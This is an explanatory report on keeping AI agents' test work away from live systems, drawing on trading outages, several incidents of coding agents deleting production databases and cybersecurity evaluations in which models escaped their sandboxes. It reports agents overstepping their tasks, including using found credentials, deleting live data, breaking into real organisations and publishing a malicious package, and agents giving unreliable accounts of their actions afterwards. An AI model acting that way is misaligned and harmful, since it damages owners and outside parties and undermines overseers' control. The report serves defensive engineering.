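The testers knew that the test environment was built for the study, so they had little reason to fear a dangerous command. They would presumably have been more careful on their own projects. But this can't easily explain the decline over a session, because they knew about the test environment from the start. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40 per cent of those that overstepped the task. They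 did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they still approved too many for such review to be relied on where a single approval can delete a company's data.

Adding tired reviewers to the automated check would have helped very little. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent), and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, which would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. But the text of these commands was enough to show that they were dangerous. A command to empty a database folder is routine on staging but disastrous in production, and an automated check that reads the same text as the agent may be no better than the agent at telling which environment the command will run in. Anthropic, which made the check the default for most users in August 2026, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

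In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation also wears away the skills that reviewers need. If they are right, people will get worse at reviewing from one session to the next as well as within each session. An organisation can reduce the number of prompts right away. The tea shop's owner could let the agent work in staging without asking, and have the harness stop it for her approval only before an action that affects the live shop and can't be undone. She might then see two requests a week instead of two hundred, and have time to read them.

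## Moving code and standby systems into live use

One of the requests the tea shop's owner gets each week will probably be for a release, which moves new code from a test environment onto the live system. Organisations normally try to keep the two apart, but a release connects them on purpose. Code that is being tested can be live five minutes later, and during those minutes some servers may run the new version while others still run the old one.

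Standby systems carry a similar risk. A standby is a second copy of the live system that takes over if the main one fails. It has real data and connections, so it isn't a test environment, but it should affect nobody until staff need it. An incomplete release cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, and a standby that staff had left running disrupted the opening of the New York Stock Exchange in 2023.

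### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight wrote new router code for an NYSE programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August 2012.

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. A "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code.

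Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything started Power Peg after that, it would send child orders indefinitely.

On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

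Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg started on those servers too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle, according to the SEC (2013).

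### Was Power Peg test code?

The SEC describes Power Peg as a function that Knight had used and then discontinued, with a counter that tracked how much of each parent order had traded. It never calls Power Peg test code, so its findings don't support the common retelling in which test code reached the live market.

Nanex, a market technology firm, was an early source of the other version. Within days, the International Business Times reported its theory that Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its trading programs. Nanex had seen shares in the energy company Exelon being bought high and sold low about 40 times a second, at a loss of some 15 cents on each pair of trades. It reasoned that a test program doesn't handle real money, so it doesn't need to track its position. That was a sensible guess from the trades alone, but a live function that has lost its counter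 also trades without regard to what it has already bought.

Knight did confuse test and live data ten months earlier. After a weekend disaster recovery exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using the test data on Monday morning to generate automated quotes. The SEC puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added the test data to a checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, and in August 2012 it lost about sixty times as much.

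### The New York Stock Exchange, 24 January 2023

The NYSE normally opens trading in a listed share at 9:30 a.m. with an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price. On 24 January 2023 the exchange skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to the previous evening.

Staff had switched on the backup trading system for hardware maintenance. Afterward, they ran the shutdown commands on the primary system, which was already off, so the backup stayed on. GitLab's engineer had made the same kind of mistake by running the right command on the wrong machine. At about 11 p.m., an automated check on the backup failed because the maintenance was incomplete and the backup was still running. Staff knew about the maintenance, assumed it explained the whole failure, and marked the check as resolved.

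The primary system started shortly after midnight. At 1:01 a.m. the service that combines prices from all US exchanges began accepting connections, and both the primary and the backup tried to connect. For the 2,824 securities, the backup connected first and sent quotes with a price and quantity of zero, left over from the maintenance. The primary system normally publishes no quote for a security until that security's auction has run. But the zero quotes came back to the primary system through the exchange's own data feed, marked as that day's quotes, so the software treated the auctions as complete.

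Staff noticed the two systems running together, and at 1:48 they shut down the backup and restarted the primary. The restart cleared the incorrect information from the primary, but the data feed still held it and sent it again when the primary reconnected. By 3:33 staff believed they had solved the problem.

At 9:30 the 2,824 securities went straight into continuous trading without an opening auction. Some first trades took place far from the prevailing price, and one company's shares swung by more than 27 per cent within milliseconds. Automatic rules paused trading in 84 securities. Staff could see that each security was open, but the NYSE had no procedure for checking whether an auction had opened it. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were operational. At about 10:09 it discovered that auctions had been missed, and at 10:53 it still didn't know how many.

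The NYSE later paid over $5.77 million in claims and a $9 million penalty. It also had to cancel more than 4,000 trades, or 4,341 by its own count, according to Goodkind's *New York Stock Exchange blames ‘manual error’ for trading glitch*. Goodkind suggested that a manual test of the emergency system had gone wrong, but the SEC found that the work was planned maintenance. In its first explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *NYSE stock trading glitch was ‘manual’ error* (2023), the NYSE mentioned only a manual error in its disaster recovery configuration.

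### A release procedure

Suppose the tea shop has grown to four servers and the programmer wants to release a new refund routine. She should first delete the old routine in a separate release and confirm that it is gone from every server. Knight planned to delete Power Peg in the same release that added the new code, so the server that missed the release still had Power Peg. Deleting it earlier would also have made Knight's rollback safer, because removing the new code would not have brought Power Peg back into use.

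The new routine also needs a new flag. A server that misses the release will then have no rule for that flag, and she can have it reject the refund with an error. At Knight, the same "yes" meant one thing on seven servers and another on the eighth, and nothing in the order let the router or the technicians tell the difference.

Before she turns the flag on, software should compare the code on all four servers. Each server can compute a short fingerprint of its files, which changes if any file changes. The list of servers to check should come from the system that distributes customers' requests among them. If it comes from the release script, any server missing from the script will also be missing from the check.

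Identical code doesn't help if a server starts with wrong information, as the NYSE's primary system did when staff restarted it. A restart clears a system's memory, but the system may then refill it from sources that the restart didn't clear. The programmer should write down what must be true before the shop opens (no refunds waiting, yesterday's totals closed, the standby off) and have the software check each item separately. If the NYSE's system had reported separate results, staff would have seen one expected failure and one unexpected failure. The exchange now checks at start-up that the backup is off, and requires a second approval before anyone marks a failed check as successful. It also keeps its own record of which auctions have run, instead of inferring this from quotes.

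Then she should turn the routine on for one product, with a low cap on total refunds. Knight installed its code in stages but began using it everywhere on the same morning, so the stages gave little protection. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, but that limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once. Such a cap doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular fault.

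The procedure also needs a stop switch, a written rule for when to use it, and a rehearsal. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Going back to the previous version does not replace stopping, because orders keep arriving while the code changes. At the shop, the programmer should stop refunds before looking for the cause.

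A stop switch wouldn't have helped the NYSE at 9:30, because nobody knew anything was wrong. Monitoring has to measure the result that matters. The exchange needed to check whether an auction had run, and the shop needs to check whether the refunds paid match those customers requested.

### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), was in force when Knight failed, and Knight's penalty was the first under it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) sets more detailed requirements for the EU.

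| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU rules on algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test environment | No specific requirement | Required for most tests of a trading algorithm's behaviour |
| Approval of a release | No specific requirement | A person whom senior management has designated, with a record of who made and who approved each change |
| Limits on orders | Financial limits set in advance; blocks on erroneous and duplicate orders | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages; further limits set before deployment |
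| Stopping | No specific requirement | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders; automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions |
| Control over the limits | The broker's "direct and exclusive control" | Where clients trade through a firm's connection, only the firm may change its limits on them |
| Yearly review | Required, with certification by the chief executive | Required, with approval by senior management |

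The US rule covers more than the table suggests. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and the SEC found that Knight had broken this general duty partly because it lacked adequate controls over code releases. But a firm must work out for itself what the duty involves, whereas the EU rules specify many of the steps.

A separate test environment probably wouldn't have saved Knight, because the new code worked on the seven servers that had it and would most likely have passed a test. The EU's automatic shutdown after repeated executions addresses the actual failure more directly. So does a check in the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that a program caught in a loop can't exceed the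 parent order. The briefing isn't binding. It followed a review in which regulators found that firms' pre-trade controls were "not always robust".

### When agents write and release the code

Anthropic told Nolan in March 2026 that AI generated 70 to 90 per cent of its code. An Amazon engineer told her that people relied on AI so heavily that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. She also cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that models leave unused code behind. An organisation that releases AI-generated code without removing the unused parts will accumulate functions like Power Peg much faster than Knight did.

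The measurements Nolan cites mostly concern older models. CodeRabbit, a code review company with an interest in the result, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. Newer models write better code, but a passed test still isn't proof that a change is fit for release to the live system. CodeRabbit's David Loker described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about his company's systems and would have taken down its live database.

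It is harder to establish whether agents have caused large outages. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, while Amazon called it a user error. Internal documents about later outages initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. If Amazon is right, the case for limits on exposure is just as strong, because the limits have to contain mistakes by both people and agents.

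Agents also change the number and size of releases. ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that makes forty small changes to the tea shop in a day could cause this, even if the programmer glances at every one. She could require a full test whenever the live code differs by more than a set amount from the last version that passed one.

An agent could do much of the work that people skipped in these incidents. It could compare all eight servers, read all 97 emails, and look for unused functions. A second technician might not have done any of these reliably every week. The agent's findings are useful as warnings, but the release shouldn't depend on them alone, because an agent that misunderstood something when it wrote the code may repeat the mistake when it checks the code.

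The checks that can block a release therefore need to stay out of the agent's control: the comparison of versions, the cap on exposure, the authority to mark a failed check as resolved, and the approval for live use. If an agent's task is to complete a release and a check fails, editing the check may be the quickest way to finish. Under ESMA's standard for human traders, which fits this case well, a limit counts as a "hard block" only if traders can't change it or get round it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. For the tea shop, that means a cap on the day's total refunds, kept in a service whose settings the agent's credentials can't change. A cap on each refund would not be enough, because the agent could issue twelve refunds of £50 instead of one of £600.

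The agent should, however, be able to use the stop switch, since halting refunds unnecessarily usually costs the shop less than issuing wrong ones for an hour. Only the owner or the programmer should be able to turn refunds back on. A similar European Commission rule allows only a designated member of staff to restart a trading system that has shut down automatically because of repeated executions.

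## Limiting what an agent on test work can reach

A daily refund cap that the agent can't change protects the tea shop even when the agent is wrong about what its refunds will do. Similarly, the programmer can set up test work so that an agent that wrongly believes it is in staging can't reach the live shop. Agents deleted at least four live databases between July 2025 and July 2026 because nobody had done this. The PocketOS case shows most clearly how one weak point led to the next.

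### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It ran its systems on Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, used the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He described the deletion a day later, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

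The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a key or password didn't match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage where Railway keeps a database. It searched for the token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions.

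The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume that held the live database. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

The next day, a Saturday, car rental companies had renters at the counter whose bookings they couldn't find. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

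Crane announced on Sunday that he had his data back, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Railway keeps off-site copies of its customers' data in case a data centre fails, whether or not they have set up backups. No data was permanently lost, but PocketOS and its customers had to work for two days as if it had been.

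### What Crane, Railway and Cursor said

Crane blamed both suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment, and its instructions and his own project's rules told the agent not to take destructive steps unasked. Railway had an API that deleted data without requiring confirmation, backups that were deleted along with the original data, and tokens that he said nobody could restrict. He concluded that written rules are only advice to a model, and that the tokens and the API should enforce the limits.

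Railway accepted part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote for the company that its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. His explanation of the backups differs a little from Crane's. He wrote that the old API call also deleted the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable on screen.

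Crane says Railway had no narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and says Crane's had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. So Crane seems to have been wrong about which tokens existed, though he seems right that nothing warned him.

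Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no reply, so Cursor's side has to come from the product claims that Crane quotes. Those claims may have had some substance, because the agent sent its request with `curl`, a general program for web requests, and a filter for dangerous commands would have detected a problem only if it could interpret calls to Railway's API.

Neither Crane nor Railway explained how an agent on a staging task came to have the live volume's number. Abdelwahab says Railway's environments keep an action in one from affecting another, which makes the agent's access to that number harder to explain.

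### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as a written confession, and news reports repeated it.

The agent's explanation of the deletion is poor evidence of its reasons. The model wrote it afterward, in reply to a question that assumed it was at fault, with the rules and the outcome already in its context. Another model given the same transcript could have written much the same thing without having deleted anything. One of the rules it quoted concerns git, a program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't obviously cover storage volumes. The record of commands is better evidence. It can show that the agent searched for a token and sent the request, but not whether the agent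 took the volume for a staging one or never considered which environment it belonged to.

Replit's agent had written a similar account nine months earlier, after deleting a live database. It said that it had panicked and that the user couldn't roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reports that the user then recovered the data himself. Since the agent was wrong about the rollback, there is little reason to accept its claim that it panicked, which nobody could check.

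Fortunately, the defences against such a deletion don't depend on knowing why the agent did it.

### Replit: one database for both purposes

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts apps for people who may not be programmers. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

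SaaStr says the underlying cause was that the app's preview and live versions used the same database, which Lemkin's team hadn't imagined was possible. The team had also told the agent to change nothing, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. There was no test database for the agent to confuse with the live one, so even an agent that knew exactly where it was would have been developing on customers' data.

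Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the production database. It works on the development database and can read live data only through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Under an older system, a user who copied an app also copied its database address, so two apps and their live versions could share one database without their owners realising. Replit did not shut down the last of those shared databases until 8 June 2026.

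### Grigorev: the record that came back

Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted his live system after he had corrected his original mistake. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a new website to Amazon's cloud on 26 February 2026. Terraform creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description, and keeps a "state file" that lists what it has created. Against Claude's advice, he had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his existing course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

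The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. On the new one, Terraform had no record of the course platform and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources.

The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current state file with it, which Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. That command deletes whatever the state file lists. A few minutes earlier the file had listed duplicates, but now it listed the live platform, with two and a half years of homework and projects. Deleting the database also deleted its automated backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored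 it 24 hours after the deletion.

The duplicates were created because the record was missing, and restoring it caused the deletion. A careful reviewer who approved `terraform destroy` before the files were swapped would also have approved it afterwards, because the command looked the same even though its effect was entirely different. Grigorev thought the command looked logical and let it run.

### Claude Opus 5: a live address in a disposable slot

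The fourth deletion happened on 28 July 2026, after a developer gave Claude Opus 5 full access to the live Supabase database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure unsupervised. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma used a second, disposable "shadow" database for the comparison, and the agent gave it the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

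Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself. Hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user has to enter an address by hand. Prisma's manual warned against using the live database's address, but the tool did not prevent it.

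The developer lost all 22 database tables, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on his Reddit post. The losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder that didn't include two of the tables, so those disappeared completely. The agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

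Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command could also mean that the agent knew the database was live but didn't know Prisma would empty it. Better information about the environment would have helped only in the first case, while a login without permission to delete tables would have prevented the loss in both.

### Setting up the separation

Security standards required separate environments long before coding agents existed. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lists the separation of development, test and production environments as control 8.31. Under NIST's control CM-4(1), organisations analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one. Both leave the details to the organisation. PocketOS had a staging environment, so it had at least nominally begun to separate test work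 from production.

Suppose the tea shop's programmer wants an agent to repair the refund routine in staging. She first gives staging its own account with the hosting company, so staff and software logged in to staging can't list or change anything in the live account. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and production in his new project.

She creates new keys inside the staging account and gives the agent only those. She should then try each key on the live shop, where every request should fail. If the host allows it, she should also limit what each key can do, because managing web domains doesn't require permission to delete storage.

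Issuing new keys does little good if the agent can still read the old ones. An agent can usually read any file that its user can, so searching only the project folder for old keys isn't enough. It is simpler to run the agent under a separate user account, or in a container that holds only the staging project. Settings files need the same care as keys. Madden describes a request to change one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because the settings file pointed at the live database.

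She will probably miss a key somewhere, so the agent's machine should also block outgoing connections except to the few addresses the task needs. (Developers who test agents' hacking skills need much stricter isolation.) A filter that checks only addresses can't separate staging requests from production requests when both go to the same address, as they do with Railway's API.

A staging environment needs customer records that don't belong to real people. The programmer can invent them (synthetic data) or copy the live records and replace the personal details (masked data). Masking has to be consistent across tables. If Mrs Patel becomes Mrs Green in the customer table but not in the orders table, many of the shop's functions will stop working. The customers' email addresses should end in .invalid so that messages to them can't be delivered. Using synthetic or masked data doesn't directly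 protect the live database, but it removes a common excuse for connecting a test to it.

On the live side, she turns on deletion protection, which makes the host refuse to delete a database until someone switches the protection off. Grigorev has turned it on in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, but he points out that a command can remove it. Permission to remove it should belong to a login the agent can't use. A delay works too. Railway now waits 48 hours, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. But these measures protect only the database as a whole, so they would not have saved the 22 tables in the Opus 5 case, where the database remained but its contents were gone. Only a login that can't delete tables or rows prevents that kind of loss.

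The last safeguard is a set of backups, kept in an account where the shop's everyday keys can add a copy but can't delete one. If the shop makes a copy every T hours, a deletion at a random moment loses T/2 hours of orders on average and T hours at worst. That holds only if the copies work, and GitLab's didn't. Grigorev now tests his every night with a program that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it responds. The program keeps each database until the next night's is ready.

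Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes commands, available since September, that let people and agents restore a database to an earlier moment. The restored copy goes into a separate service, so a bad restore can't overwrite the original. But the same group of commands also manages the backups and their schedules, so an agent that can use all of them may be able to interfere with the backups needed to recover from its mistakes.

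### The PocketOS deletion with these controls in place

| Control | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Staging in its own account | Probably prevents it: a live token can't delete a staging volume, and the staging account doesn't show the live volume's number |
| Credentials for one environment only | Prevents it if the token is for staging, but not if it is for production |
| No live secrets within the agent's reach | Prevents it: the agent's search finds no token |
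| Blocked outbound traffic | Prevents it only if the staging task can do without Railway's API |
| Masked or synthetic data | No effect |
| Deletion protection | A 48-hour delay lets Crane undo it; a lock that the token can't open prevents it |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | The deletion still happens, but Crane can restore recent data the same day |

Narrower tokens were Railway's main answer to Crane, but even its narrowest kind, limited to one environment, might not have prevented the deletion (second row). Crane had made the token to manage web domains, which presumably belonged to the live service, so the environment would have been production. Unless Railway also restricts what such a token can do there, the agent could still have used it to delete the live volume. A token restricted to domain operations, or one kept somewhere else, would have been safe.

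Keeping live secrets away from the agent stops the chain of events earliest and takes almost no effort. It is also easy to get wrong, because somebody has to know which files contain keys and what those keys can do. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known. The delay and the separate backups don't require that knowledge, and they would also have helped if a person had deleted the volume.

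All of these controls limit access. The alternative is to recognise and block dangerous commands, and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discusses why access boundaries matter more. The cases support his view. In three of them, the damage came from a web request, a clean-up command and a comparison, and hardly anyone would have put the comparison command, `prisma migrate diff`, on a list of forbidden commands. Warnings in the tools are little better than blocking commands. Madden notes that when older database tools refused to continue, their error messages often included the option to override this, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it.

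Prisma has an interest in this argument, since Madden uses it to introduce a new version that has no reset command and no shadow database. Without them, the July accident could not happen in the same way. The new version also marks each database with the version of its structure and blocks changes to a database with the wrong mark. This check is weaker than Madden suggests, because a good staging database has the same structure as the live one and therefore the same mark. A change meant for staging but sent to production would still run, although Madden says the check stops changes sent to the wrong address.

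### The cost of separation

Keeping test and live databases separate takes work, and developers' complaints about it are partly justified. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user accepted the reasons for having two databases but found them "a little annoying" during active development and asked for the old arrangement back. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the setup in which Lemkin lost his records.

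A more serious objection is that a separate test database hides faults. In another thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user wanted to restrict a free-text field to a fixed list of values. That change works on a development database with a few tidy rows, but it may fail on the live one if a customer has entered something that isn't on the list. The user feared that publishing the app would break the live data, and saw no way to prepare for it.

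Database copies made for agents solve much of this problem. Replit now offers a temporary, isolated copy of the production environment, where a user can try a change on real data before approving it for the live database. Neon, a database company whose technology Replit has used, offers copies called "branches". A branch shares its unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences, so creating one is quick and takes little extra storage, even when the database is large. If the agent ruins a branch, the programmer can make another. Neon, which has a commercial interest in branches, reports that agents create thousands of databases a day.

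A full copy contains real customers' data, which masking was meant to protect. It may also contain live secrets. One of the two tables that disappeared completely in the Opus 5 case was called ApiKey, and a copy of a database like that could give the agent the keys that the programmer had kept off its machine. She can mask the copy first, but masking may remove the unusual value that would have exposed the fault.

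One solution is to let the agent work on a masked copy of the database and keep a full copy that it can't read. When the agent has a change ready, a separate service applies it to the full copy and reports only whether it worked and what went wrong. In July 2026, Madden described such a service, which Prisma planned to offer for databases it hosts. Error messages can include the value that caused the error, so somebody would still have to check what the reports contain.

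Some faults will appear only in live use, even if the test data is a perfect copy, because a test environment only roughly reproduces the shop's payment company, its mail service and the number of people buying tea at once. Small releases and a cap on refunds limit the damage from these faults.

It is hard to say how much the extra work is worth, because nobody counts the shared setups in which nothing goes wrong. Grigorev's figures give a rough idea. Sharing a setup had saved him $5 to $10 a month. The deletion caused a day's outage and led him to buy a support contract that added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill, and he got his data back only because Amazon had kept a copy he didn't know about.

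The larger risk may be that people undo the separation. In the first of the two forum threads, a user recommended asking Replit's agent to write a script that copies development data into the live database. The user said this had worked with the older databases, which accepted connections from outside. Replit's ban on agents changing production doesn't help if a user pastes the live database's address into a script. At the tea shop, the programmer should treat that address as a live key and store it where only the release software can read it.

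## Running AI evaluations without touching real people and organisations

The tea shop's programmer can protect her live database by keeping its address and keys from the agent. Protecting live systems is harder for people who test whether an agent can break into computers, because part of what they want to measure is whether it can find addresses and keys it wasn't given. They often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they tell the agent to attack a target machine and retrieve a secret, the "flag", without specifying how.

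AI companies normally run filters alongside the models ordinary users get, to block hacking and other misuse. Evaluators also switch these filters off to find out what the model itself can do, which nobody knows yet when the model is new.

Such an exercise can be dangerous even though everything inside it is invented, because an unfiltered agent with orders to attack can reach the public internet if the network has a gap. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which a model runs. Anthropic reached this view after searching its own records. It began that search because OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

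### Four exercises with an open connection

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. It disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. The evaluation firm Irregular had built all four exercises. Each time, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a connection was open. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

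The earliest case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It could no longer finish, so it tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the harness wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for the target, found a way onto the internet and came across an outside organisation's machine. It mistook this machine for part of the exercise, gained full control of it, collected more credentials and read personal information about one person. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

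Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of an invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the correct target without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model attacked this company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the closely studied run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and apparently deleted an account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact it had found.

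A document in the exercise led Claude Mythos 5 to act outside the test environment. The document contained instructions for the invented company's developers to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers get their software. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

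The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package. The run timed out while the model was preparing another package.

The fourth case involved an internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target was set to shut down after 24 hours, and did so while the model was still working. The model went looking for the target, reached the internet and concluded that it was inside a replica. It scanned nearby network addresses and assumed the machines there were other competitors' targets. The machines belonged to unrelated organisations, and the model broke into some of them. It stopped after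 it recognised the name of a real company and decided that the company was out of scope.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it also blamed the models, for explaining away evidence that the internet was real and for taking harmful actions to finish a task. Three of the models went outside the exercise only after they had failed at the intended target or lost contact with it. Mythos 5 followed a clue in the exercise, and Anthropic thinks publishing a package may have been the intended solution. If it was, the exercise needed a private copy of the package registry, where the agent could publish packages without anyone outside installing them.

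### Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI

Anthropic wrote the prompt that ruled out internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied had it. In its July account, Anthropic attributes the contradiction to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the faulty setup until Anthropic's review.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* gives a slightly different account, from an unnamed source familiar with the matter. The source said the sandbox had internet access so that evaluators could get a realistic picture of the models' abilities, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The two accounts would call for different remedies. A network test would catch an accidental connection, but a tester who believes the connection is intentional may leave it open. Both companies would have to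 compare the prompt with the network settings to catch the contradiction.

OpenAI disclosed a very similar case on 4 August. Its models had internet access by mistake during a test with Irregular, and broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's invented company. This may have been the same exercise that Opus 4.7 attempted. In the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with addresses such as ctf@example.com, which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. The accounts could have come from another company's model or from the other three Opus 4.7 runs.

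Anthropic says that either company could have prevented its incidents, or at least made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs as they happened. It is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular began its own investigation, and OpenAI said it was working with the firm on a white paper about containing models during tests.

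### Tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access when it compared two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on these networks. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

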